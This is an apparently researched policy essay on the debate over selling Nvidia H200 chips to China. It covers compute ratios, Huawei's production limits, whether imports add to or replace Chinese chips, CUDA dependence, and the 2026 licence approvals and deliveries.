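Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in chips. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he calls chip controls the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI. He notes that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, have both publicly named the controls as the biggest constraint on AI development in China.

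The two sides disagree even on how much compute China has now. ITIF gives China about a quarter of the world's capacity and the United States 44%. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* gives China 14% and the United States 74% as of mid-2025. ITIF seems to count data centres in general, while the Atlantic Council counts only AI computing. The Atlantic Council's measure is better for a decision about AI chips.

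McGuire is defending a policy he worked on in the Biden administration. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he explains the reasoning behind it. By 2021 and 2022, officials expected "scaling laws" to hold, meaning that models would keep improving as developers put more compute into them. If AI could look unimpressive and become extremely good soon afterwards, it made sense to restrict the chips before the models were dangerous.

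The same theory explains why McGuire objects to selling old chips. He estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s in a year would at least triple the compute that China could add domestically in 2026. Huang agrees with him that large numbers of weaker chips are good enough for serious work, but they disagree about how many chips Huawei can make. Huang concludes that China can manage without Nvidia, while McGuire concludes that Nvidia shouldn't supply China with weaker chips.

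McGuire also worries that Chinese companies could start competing with American companies to build data centres around the world. They haven't been able to so far because they don't have the chips to spare. With enough H200s and subsidies from Beijing, they could offer foreign customers cheap computing that is good enough for most purposes. The Atlantic Council points out that this would undermine the Trump administration's goal of making American AI technology the global standard.

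None of these writers believes that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The Atlantic Council expects Chinese companies to use H200s to compete abroad until Chinese factories catch up, and then almost certainly to drop Nvidia. Khan and colleagues think Beijing will preserve demand for domestic chips through procurement orders and restrictions on foreign ones, whatever Washington allows. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the CFR experts, adds that by imposing controls and then relaxing them, Washington has taught Beijing to become self-reliant and to expect the Americans to back down, which has weakened future American threats.

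In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and denies that there is any "stack" to be hooked on. He points to Anthropic, which uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. He says developers often move models to different chips and lose only a little efficiency. He thinks it matters whose models people use, and that Chinese companies won't use H200s to run American ones. He probably understates how hard it is for some companies to switch chips. Anthropic has some of the best engineers in the world and a great deal of money, and Huang told Patel that moving a model takes a lot of work. A small company in Shenzhen may find it much harder, though the biggest Chinese buyers are more like Anthropic.

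He also quotes McGuire's argument about timing. The administration justified selling the H200 partly on the ground that it was about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. But American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, so a rule that always allowed sales of chips 18 months behind would let China buy chips further and further ahead of anything Huawei makes. McGuire warned that this rule could have put Blackwells on sale in China by the middle of 2026. That didn't happen, but the flaw in the rule is real, and some people who favour limited sales have made the same argument.

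Khan and colleagues say that when supply is tight, every chip exported is one that would have gone to America. Zvi makes the same claim but leaves out the condition about supply, which it needs. Huang answered that American labs get the first chance to buy, which helps those labs but not a university further back in the queue.

Opponents of the sales also make concessions. Khan and colleagues find that the H200 would erode the American advantage less than the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell that Trump refused to sell. Michael Horowitz, also writing for CFR, describes the competition for AI customers as a marathon, which leaves time to recover from a mistake. He is more worried about the military competition, which could peak sooner because many American commanders think Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Zvi grants that sales would do little harm if Beijing rejected the chips,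 and that a 25% charge is better than none. He wrote that if it was too late to stop the sales, Washington should at least limit the number of chips sold.

The commercial interests on this side are less direct. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls. Huang complained to Patel that the policy sacrificed the chip industry to benefit one company. Zvi, who opposes the sales, has a financial interest in them, since he disclosed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that he owns Nvidia shares. Opposing the sales may not cost him much, though. Nvidia could already sell every chip it made, and its shares rose only about 1.3% on the news that it could sell the H200 to China, then lost half of that within a day.

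Zvi looked for a respectable case for selling and found essentially none. A reader replied in the comments that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that China has more reason to leave TSMC's factories in Taiwan alone if it is buying what they make. An embargo can also provoke a war, as the American one on Japan arguably did in 1941. Huang and Lutnick hardly mention this argument, and it deserves more attention than it gets. But it would apply equally to the most advanced chips, which almost nobody proposes to sell, and it depends on Beijing valuing the imports. A government that holds 600,000 H200s at its border probably doesn't value them enough to change its plans for Taiwan.

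### The case for a limit

The number of chips was still undecided the day before that post's critics and defenders finished arguing, and a third group thought that number was the main question.

Within days of Trump's announcement, Alasdair Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than the type (*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies need many chips to train models, serve customers and test new methods, and the advantage compounds because better products bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In his view, several million H200s could upend the AI race, while a few hundred thousand would help the Chinese companies that got them but probably leave the United States with a large advantage.

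He gives two more reasons to think a small number is tolerable. First, many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely. Second, each licence gives Washington leverage, because the Commerce Department can set its quantity and expiry date and can revoke it later. For instance, the department could withhold each approval until Beijing delivered on rare earths. The administration had already done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of chips, and six months later the Commerce Department approved 35,000.

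The April 2026 essay in AI Frontiers turns this into a general policy. Phillips-Robins wrote it with Noah Tan, a Carnegie colleague, so the two main statements of this view aren't independent. Under the proposal, the United States would keep a fixed, favourable lead in total compute instead of seeking the largest possible one. It would sell only chips about as good as those China can already make in quantity, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving China the benefits of faster American progress. It would also cap the number sold, to keep the ratio of total installed American to Chinese compute at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, a little below its level at the time.

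John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed a stricter limit in a letter to Lutnick. He would allow sales only of chips that are at most marginally better than China's own, and would hold Chinese compute to 10% of the American total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

Suppose the United States has 100 units of installed compute and China has 10. With a target ratio of 8 to 1, China may have 12.5 units, so exporters can sell it another 2.5. If the American stock then doubles to 200, China may have 25. The ratio stays the same and the gap in units doubles, but China's compute doubles too. Under Sullivan's policy, by contrast, American growth would never by itself be a reason to sell China more.

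Whether a fixed ratio is safe depends on what the compute is for. If the two countries are competing for customers, the ratio is probably the right thing to watch. But if a certain amount of compute is enough to build a model that can break into most of the world's software, the extra chips would help China reach that amount sooner, and America having eight times as much would be little comfort. Huang believes China has already passed any such threshold. If he is right, neither a cap nor a ban can stop China from reaching it.

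CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one developer, which a national total doesn't show. The few hundred thousand H200s that Phillips-Robins finds tolerable would be enough for a machine in the class of Colossus if Beijing directed them all to one lab, instead of ten smaller but still useful clusters at ten companies.

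Phillips-Robins acknowledges that even limited sales would give Chinese AI a real boost, and he saw little strategic logic in approving them without getting anything from Beijing in return. He also expects the sales to alienate allies. Washington has pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for the sake of common security, and they may wonder why they should continue while Nvidia sells to China. This is a serious weakness in his plan, because he thinks that taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tougher limits on chipmaking machines, and the machines he most wants to block come from a Dutch company.

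The AI Frontiers essay acknowledges that nobody can measure the ratio well. For 2025 alone, the administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The essay also takes the decision to export as given and considers how to minimize the harm, so it conflicts less with the case for refusal than it first appears to. Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, according to his AI Frontiers profile, and someone with his views could consistently prefer a ban but want a cap if a ban isn't possible. Huang told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing". Much of the practical dispute is therefore about how much to sell, and people choose very different amounts because they disagree about the facts.

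### Five disagreements about the facts

- **Added or replaced compute.** Huang says that China can make all the chips it needs, so that American ones mostly take the place of Huawei's. McGuire and the Institute for Progress say that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so that nearly every imported chip is an extra one.
- **Revenue and dependence.** ITIF and Lutnick expect sales to fund American research and keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Their opponents expect Beijing to admit foreign chips only for as long as it needs them.
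- **Smuggling and overseas rental.** A ban withholds less if Chinese companies can get the same chips illegally or rent them abroad. Phillips-Robins thinks that a small volume of legal sales would largely replace such access, while Khan and colleagues expect some smuggling of Blackwells to continue alongside legal H200s.
- **Technology transfer.** Liu thinks that China buys chips in order to learn how to do without them. Supporters of sales think that Huawei learns more from having the Chinese market to itself. They also disagree about how much China could learn by pressure or theft if the sales stopped.
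- **Military and economic effects.** McGuire and Horowitz think that more compute could soon change the balance of power. Huang thinks that China already has enough for the dangerous uses, and that the country that applies AI most widely will gain the most.

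## Do exported chips add to China's computing or replace its own?

In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). While Huawei can't fill its orders, American chips mostly add to Chinese compute rather than replace Huawei's. The displacement rate therefore depends on what stops Huawei from making more chips and how long that lasts.

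### What limits Chinese production

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many, and Epoch expects that gap to last until 2030.

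China can still buy some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that are good enough for making AI chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). China would struggle to replace these with its own. Chinese firms are testing a prototype, but ASML sold its first machine of that type in 2003, and it was 2018 before TSMC, using much better machines, made chips of the class that SMIC makes now.

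Many of the chips that SMIC makes don't work. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that the yield, or share of chips that work, is 5% to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips and likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. It calculates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Assuming yields of 12.5% for China and 60% for the United States and its partners, the advantage in working processors rises to between 170 and 180 times.

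Huawei has responded by making its processors smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, has two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two of about 400. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. A defect rate that gives a 12.5% yield on the larger die gives about 29% on the smaller one. More of the small dies also fit on each wafer, so each wafer produces nearly four times as many working dies. However, the resulting chip is weaker. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, took the 950's lower processing performance as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. That is probably right, but a weaker chip that SMIC can make in quantity may still be the better choice for Huawei.

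Memory is the tightest limit on how many AI chips China can make. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a factory has to thin, stack and connect memory chips without spoiling any of them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started late. The Institute for Progress cites a projection that CXMT would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which need eight each. That projection may have been too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei presented its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM.

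### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculated the total from how much memory Huawei could get from each source.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
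| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one in six of these chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a third have foreign HBM that Huawei can't easily replace. Epoch expects the Samsung stockpile to run out this year.

Epoch compares companies by converting their chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP). Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei therefore makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's software gets more work out of each chip and TPP doesn't measure memory.

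Figures for the other Chinese designers are less reliable. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, the most important of them, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times as many as the year before. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes both companies as gaining share, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' expectations. But Chinese companies could reach 90% simply because few foreign chips were getting in, so market share is a poor guide to output. The Institute for Progress uses an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that all the designers other than Huawei together produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. If that ratio still holds, China will make the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s in 2026.

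SMIC could make many more processors than this. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building factories. Geopolitechs relays a *Financial Times* report that three were under construction, with more combined capacity than SMIC then had on comparable lines. SemiAnalysis is far more optimistic about Chinese processors than the Institute for Progress, but both expect a shortage of HBM to limit the number of finished chips.

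The US government's estimate for 2025 was 200,000 Huawei chips, while SemiAnalysis's was 800,000. One cause of the gap is the difference between dies and finished chips. McGuire reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies would make 750,000 chips if Huawei had enough HBM. The same firm's work can therefore support very different numbers, depending on whether the memory shortage is taken into account.

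Another cause is that Huawei's output relied on foreign parts, so it wasn't a measure of what China could make by itself. TSMC illicitly made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei through 2024, and Huawei stockpiled Korean HBM before the United States restricted it. According to the Institute for Progress, every Huawei AI chip that independent analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained foreign dies and memory. Epoch's later estimate of 800,000 suggests that the high figure was about right for Huawei's output, though the low one may have been closer to what China could have made alone. The high figure mattered more for a decision about exports in 2025, but the low one is probably more relevant for 2027, since the stockpiles will be gone.

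### Rebuilding the Institute for Progress forecast

In the best-known estimate of the effect of H200 sales, Khan and colleagues forecast that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute from chips produced in 2026 as China would. With unrestricted H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. Readers can rebuild most of this estimate from their published inputs and those of the October report on Blackwells. Compute is measured in units of one B300.

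1. **American production.** Nvidia makes 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026. It has 63% of the market, so all American designers together make 6.89 million.
2. **The American share.** Three-quarters of these go to the United States and a quarter to its partners, which leaves 5.17 million.
3. **Chinese production.** Two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, average 111,000. Adding half as much again for other designers gives 167,000.
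4. **The ratio.** Dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives 31.

The range of 21 to 49 comes from the choice of number format. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 8 bits it does 5,000 trillion, which gives 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. The Ascend 910C has no 4-bit mode, so its score stays the same. Counting everything at 8 bits raises the value of Chinese chips relative to a B300 by half, which lowers the ratio from 31 to about 21 (31 ÷ 1.5). If American companies use 4-bit calculation, each B300 does three times as many operations as it does at 8 bits. Khan and colleagues assumed that about 70% of American compute could benefit, which multiplies the American total by 0.3 + (0.7 × 3) = 2.4 and raises the ratio from about 21 to about 49.

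Khan and colleagues had no good way to know how many H200s China would buy, so they used several scenarios. In the most cautious, China's demand equals 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the most aggressive, China accounts for 45% of the revenue of the whole American AI chip industry. Apart from subsidies of up to $15 billion, Chinese buyers spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells but get only 70% as much compute for the money. China also keeps smuggling Blackwells, equal to 4% of American output.

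The table shows the cautious scenario without the subsidy, assuming American production can grow to fill the extra orders. The units are millions of B300s running at 8 bits.

| | Only 8-bit calculation | 4-bit where possible |
|---|---|---|
| US additions | 5.17 | 12.4 |
| Chinese production | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smuggled Blackwells | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| H200 imports | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ratio | 3.9 | 6.6 |

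Khan and colleagues get 4.0 and 6.7. At the other extreme, where China buys far more and every chip it buys is one that another customer goes without, their ratios are 1.3 and 2.1. (Their summary gives the low end as 1.2.)

The table's most controversial assumption is that Chinese production stays the same however many H200s arrive, which means a displacement rate of zero for domestic chips. At these volumes, the assumption makes little difference. In the cautious scenario, imports are about three times as large as domestic production. Even if H200s drove every Chinese AI chip off the market, which nobody expects, the loss would offset less than a third of the imports. The rest would be a net addition unless China also cut back on smuggled or rented chips. Displacement could matter much more for a small sale, since fifty thousand H200s could, in principle, all replace Ascends.

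Demand is a bigger uncertainty. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if nobody restricted sales, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AI Frontiers noted reports in April 2026 that Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, which seemed to support the estimate, but far fewer arrived.

### The forecast against 2026

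Events tested only part of the forecast. The United States neither banned exports completely nor allowed unlimited sales, so the forecast of 6.7 to 1.2 is about a policy that nobody tried. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in its last reported quarter would be 50,000 to 100,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 to $50,000 each. Beijing's import limits kept out many more.

The production figures are easier to check. One B300 equals about 3.8 H100s in TPP, so Khan and colleagues' forecast for Huawei's 2026 production comes to about 420,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of 880,000 is more than twice that, and higher than both forecasts that went into the average. Khan and colleagues also underestimated Nvidia's production, at 16.4 million against Epoch's 23 million, but by a smaller proportion.

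Measured by TPP, the same calculation with Epoch's numbers gives 27.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.32 million for China, a ratio of about 21 instead of 31. At 8 bits the ratio would be roughly 14, well below the 21 that Khan and colleagues gave as their lowest figure without exports or smuggling. The Ascend 950 can also do 4-bit calculation, which undermines the top of their range, because they had assumed that China could get this capability only from smuggled Blackwells.

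The forecast was therefore too favourable to the United States, but its main point, that China makes a small fraction of what America makes, was right. McGuire's forecast was somewhat better because it included a high case. He expected Huawei to make 1 million chips in 2026 and considered 2 million very aggressive. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between. He expected Huawei's output to be under 3% of Nvidia's in the first case and 4% in the second. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises the Epoch research, puts the gap at about 25 times.

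Huawei beat the forecasts partly by using memory that the forecasts had left out. Half of its 2026 chips don't need HBM. These chips are useful mainly for the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's text, and much less useful for producing the answer, which depends on memory bandwidth. TPP doesn't reflect this weakness, so the error in the forecasts may be smaller than it appears.

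The assumption of no smuggling was much less realistic. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The Institute for Progress's October report included a scenario with no exports but with 4% of American chips smuggled, and the ratio fell from 31 to about 12. The range of 21 to 49 assumes no smuggling, so it should not be quoted as America's actual lead in new compute.

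An estimate by Epoch, based on customs records, gives an even smaller lead. The United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026 and 72% of all the compute acquired since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article from Taiwan. China's share was about 10%. The article doesn't say what period that share covers, but the ratio is between 7 and 8 to 1 with either American figure. China had a larger share of the chips, 18%, because many of its chips were weak. The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips passing through Taiwan for packaging, so it should work better for Nvidia's chips than for those that Huawei packages in China.

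### New chips and installed chips

These forecasts are all compatible with AI Frontiers' estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much installed compute as China. Khan and colleagues counted one year's production, while AI Frontiers counted all the chips already in use, including those that China bought, smuggled or had made abroad in earlier years.

One of those older sources was TSMC, which made Huawei enough Ascend dies for about 290,000 B300-equivalents, or 1.1 million H100s. That is more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. Nvidia also made about 1.46 million H20s for China in 2024 and 2025, but in processing speed they equal only about 220,000 H100s.

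The old chips are quickly losing importance. Total installed AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of compute is less than a year old. Growth in new sales has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If growth in installed compute slows to match, the share less than a year old will fall to about 60%.

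Suppose the United States starts a year with 100 units of installed compute and China with 10, and the American total grows 3.3-fold, a gain of 230 units. If the United States adds 21 times as much as China, China gains 11 units and the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises from 10 to nearly 16. If it adds only 8 times as much, China gains 29 units and the ratio falls to about 8.5. A year of large imports could therefore make the ratio fall instead of rise, even though American companies would still be adding far more compute than Chinese ones.

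Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese installed computing capacity are uncertain. The Institute for Progress put the American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at only five to one in October 2025. Much of China's stock dates from before export controls were tight, so a lower ratio today doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

### Would subsidised factories give way to imports?

Beijing supports chipmakers with money and their customers with cheap electricity. It also reserves part of the market for Chinese chips.

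The money comes largely through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (some $47 billion) in 2024, for a total close to $100 billion. The fund buys shares in companies, so not all of this is subsidy, but it takes risks that private investors might refuse. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to 500 billion yuan more in chip incentives.

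Cheap electricity helps make up for the inefficiency of Chinese chips. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix. With electricity at half price, a CloudMatrix owner's power bill for the same computing is only about 25% higher than that of a Blackwell owner who pays full price.

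Procurement rules may matter more than either. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips. Huawei can count on these customers no matter how good or cheap Nvidia's chips are.

Huawei has guaranteed buyers and a backlog of orders, so it has little reason to cut production when imports arrive. Khan and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would increase production of Ascend dies about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026.

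Zvi suggests in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* that Huawei might start exporting in earnest if America sold China so many chips that it had compute to spare. Huawei's decision in September to keep its chips at home makes this more plausible. If imported H200s met enough Chinese demand, Huawei could sell its Ascends abroad, and the imports would add less to China's compute than they seemed to. Nvidia would then face more competition from Huawei in other countries, which supporters of selling hope to avoid.

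ITIF, however, expects American sales to divert money from Chinese chipmakers. This can happen even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, because competition from Nvidia should lower the price Huawei can charge. Huawei would then earn less on each Ascend and have less to spend on the next one. Beijing can replace the lost profit, but at some cost.

Huawei also learns more from some customers than from others. Khan and colleagues note in a footnote that state-backed buyers could take all of Huawei's chips and still help it improve less than an expert lab such as DeepSeek would. A complete American export ban might lead Beijing to send the chips to DeepSeek instead, which would do more to improve Huawei's software. Geopolitechs describes a possible outcome in which customers are used to local suppliers and developers are tied to Chinese software.

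Khan and colleagues reply that it has already begun. Beijing got DeepSeek to work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips and could rent Blackwells, and the effort contributed to a failed training run. They add that better software is of little use if Huawei can't make many chips. The second reply is persuasive for 2026 but gets weaker with time. Software improvements last, so a company that spends two years making them while chips are scarce will be in a better position when the shortage ends.

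Huawei's backlog is hard to reconcile with ITIF's other claim, that China has surplus computing capacity. A construction boom left some Chinese data centres partly empty, but that doesn't mean China has a surplus of good AI chips. If it did, Huawei would have had chips to export.

For 2026, the evidence strongly favours a low displacement rate for Chinese chips. Huawei nearly doubled its output, apparently used all the suitable memory it could find, and still couldn't meet demand. Too few H200s were licensed to show what large imports would do, so this conclusion is partly inferred from the shortage. The rate will probably rise as the shortage eases. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. H200s sold now would still be running then, so buyers might order fewer of the Ascend chips that Huawei could by then make.

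### The Tianhe-2 precedent

People who think that export controls speed up Chinese substitution often cite Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that became the world's fastest in 2013. It used Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators, and its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) with newer Intel chips. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply those chips, after concluding that Chinese supercomputing centres were using American parts for work connected with nuclear weapons.

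In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and ran on 40,960 Chinese processors. Most of the work on it must have started before the United States refused to let Intel sell chips for Tianhe-2, so it is weak evidence that export controls push China to make its own. Designing a new processor usually takes several years, and TaihuLight appeared only a little over a year after the refusal. The Sunway line had already powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, and TaihuLight came from a different institution than Tianhe-2.

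The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better test. The university replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018 with about the peak speed planned for 2015. Washington's refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years and led the university to use a Chinese chip where it would otherwise have used Intel's. But the university presented its accelerator in the summer of 2015, so it had probably begun the design before the refusal.

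This one case shows that refusing to sell chips doesn't stop a determined state from building a fast computer. Whether the refusal made China self-sufficient sooner is unknown, because nobody knows what the Sunway and Tianhe teams would have done if they could have bought Intel's chips. The case is also a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make. TaihuLight used ordinary memory and needed less than 3% of the number of processors Huawei will make in 2026. The state could pay for a single prestige machine even if the chip yield was low. In 2015 the US was blocking sales of finished chips to a few institutions and had nothing like today's restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

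The Ascend 950PR is a closer parallel. Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory, so it designed this chip to work without it and will make about 750,000 this year. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

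## Do revenue and dependence survive Beijing's control of purchases?

Supporters of selling H200s to China can accept that the chips add to Chinese compute and still think the sales are worthwhile, because they expect them to help pay for Nvidia's research and keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia's software. That reliance would give Washington leverage. Both benefits depend on Chinese companies buying a lot of chips, but in 2026 Beijing blocked most of the purchases they wanted to make.

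### How a chip creates dependence

Developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. They describe a model in a general toolkit such as PyTorch, which breaks the calculation into standard steps, like multiplying two grids of numbers. For each step, the toolkit calls a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing and running kernels, includes large libraries of finished ones, so most developers never need to write their own. Nvidia has refined these libraries for nearly two decades, according to Just Security.

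A lab that moves to Huawei's chips has to use Huawei's libraries and rewrite any kernels it wrote for Nvidia's. It also has to check the results, because small differences in rounding can build up and spoil a training run that lasts for weeks. Its engineers have to learn new debugging tools and new networking equipment, since Nvidia's is proprietary. The longer a company stays with Nvidia, the more CUDA code it writes and the more CUDA specialists it hires, so moving gets more expensive.

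Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips and could get the same computing from Huawei for $900 million, but moving its software would cost a one-time $300 million. The company would need three years to earn that back, and both suppliers would have new chips by then, so it will probably stay with Nvidia. Now suppose it sees a one-in-four chance each year that Washington will cut off its supply, which would cost it $800 million in lost business. That risk adds an expected $200 million a year to the cost of staying, so the move would pay for itself in one year.

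Dependence is therefore awkward to use as leverage. Washington can pressure Chinese companies only if they believe it might cut off the chips, but that belief also gives them good reason to start moving their software to other chips now. Washington gave them grounds to believe this in April 2025, when it abruptly stopped sales of the H20.

### How a government can loosen the hold

Beijing can make Nvidia's supply unreliable too, by rationing imports. A company that can't tell whether it will get 10,000 H200s or 75,000 has to keep its software working on Chinese chips as well. Once it has done that, it has already paid most of the cost of switching.

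A government can also order companies to buy domestic chips, as Beijing has done for data centres with state funding. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, reports that early in 2026 Beijing was considering a subtler rule, which would have required companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with each order of H200s. Every Nvidia sale would then have brought a Chinese chipmaker a sale as well, and the buyer would have had to make its software work on both kinds of chip.

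Another way is to pay for software that runs on any chip. A compiler can translate a single version of a kernel into instructions for several kinds of chip, so developers don't have to write each version by hand. A good compiler of this kind is expensive to write, and much of the benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it, so private firms may spend too little on it and a state has reason to fund it. Just Security reports that Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' chips, and links such projects to China's national strategy and its chip investment fund. It is unclear how much public money has gone into this kind of software, and the translated code often runs more slowly than code that engineers have tuned for one chip.

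These measures work better for inference than for training. To run a finished model, a company needs fewer kernels and can divide the work among small groups of chips, so a fault in one group doesn't stop the others. Training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks. DeepSeek has adapted its software to run its models on Chinese chips, but it still depends on American ones for training.

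### What Washington approved and what arrived

The best evidence on American licences is a set of normally confidential licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026 using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

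The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS dated its tables 11 May and marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The tables record what Washington was willing to sell, but not what happened after that.

| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for licences | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
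| Washington approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia sold under licence | Perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 | Quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Several large internet companies had received | About 10,000 each | By early November 2026 |

The number sold is inferred from Nvidia's revenue. If "several" companies means three to six, they had received 30,000 to 60,000 chips in total, or 3% to 7% of the number Washington approved.

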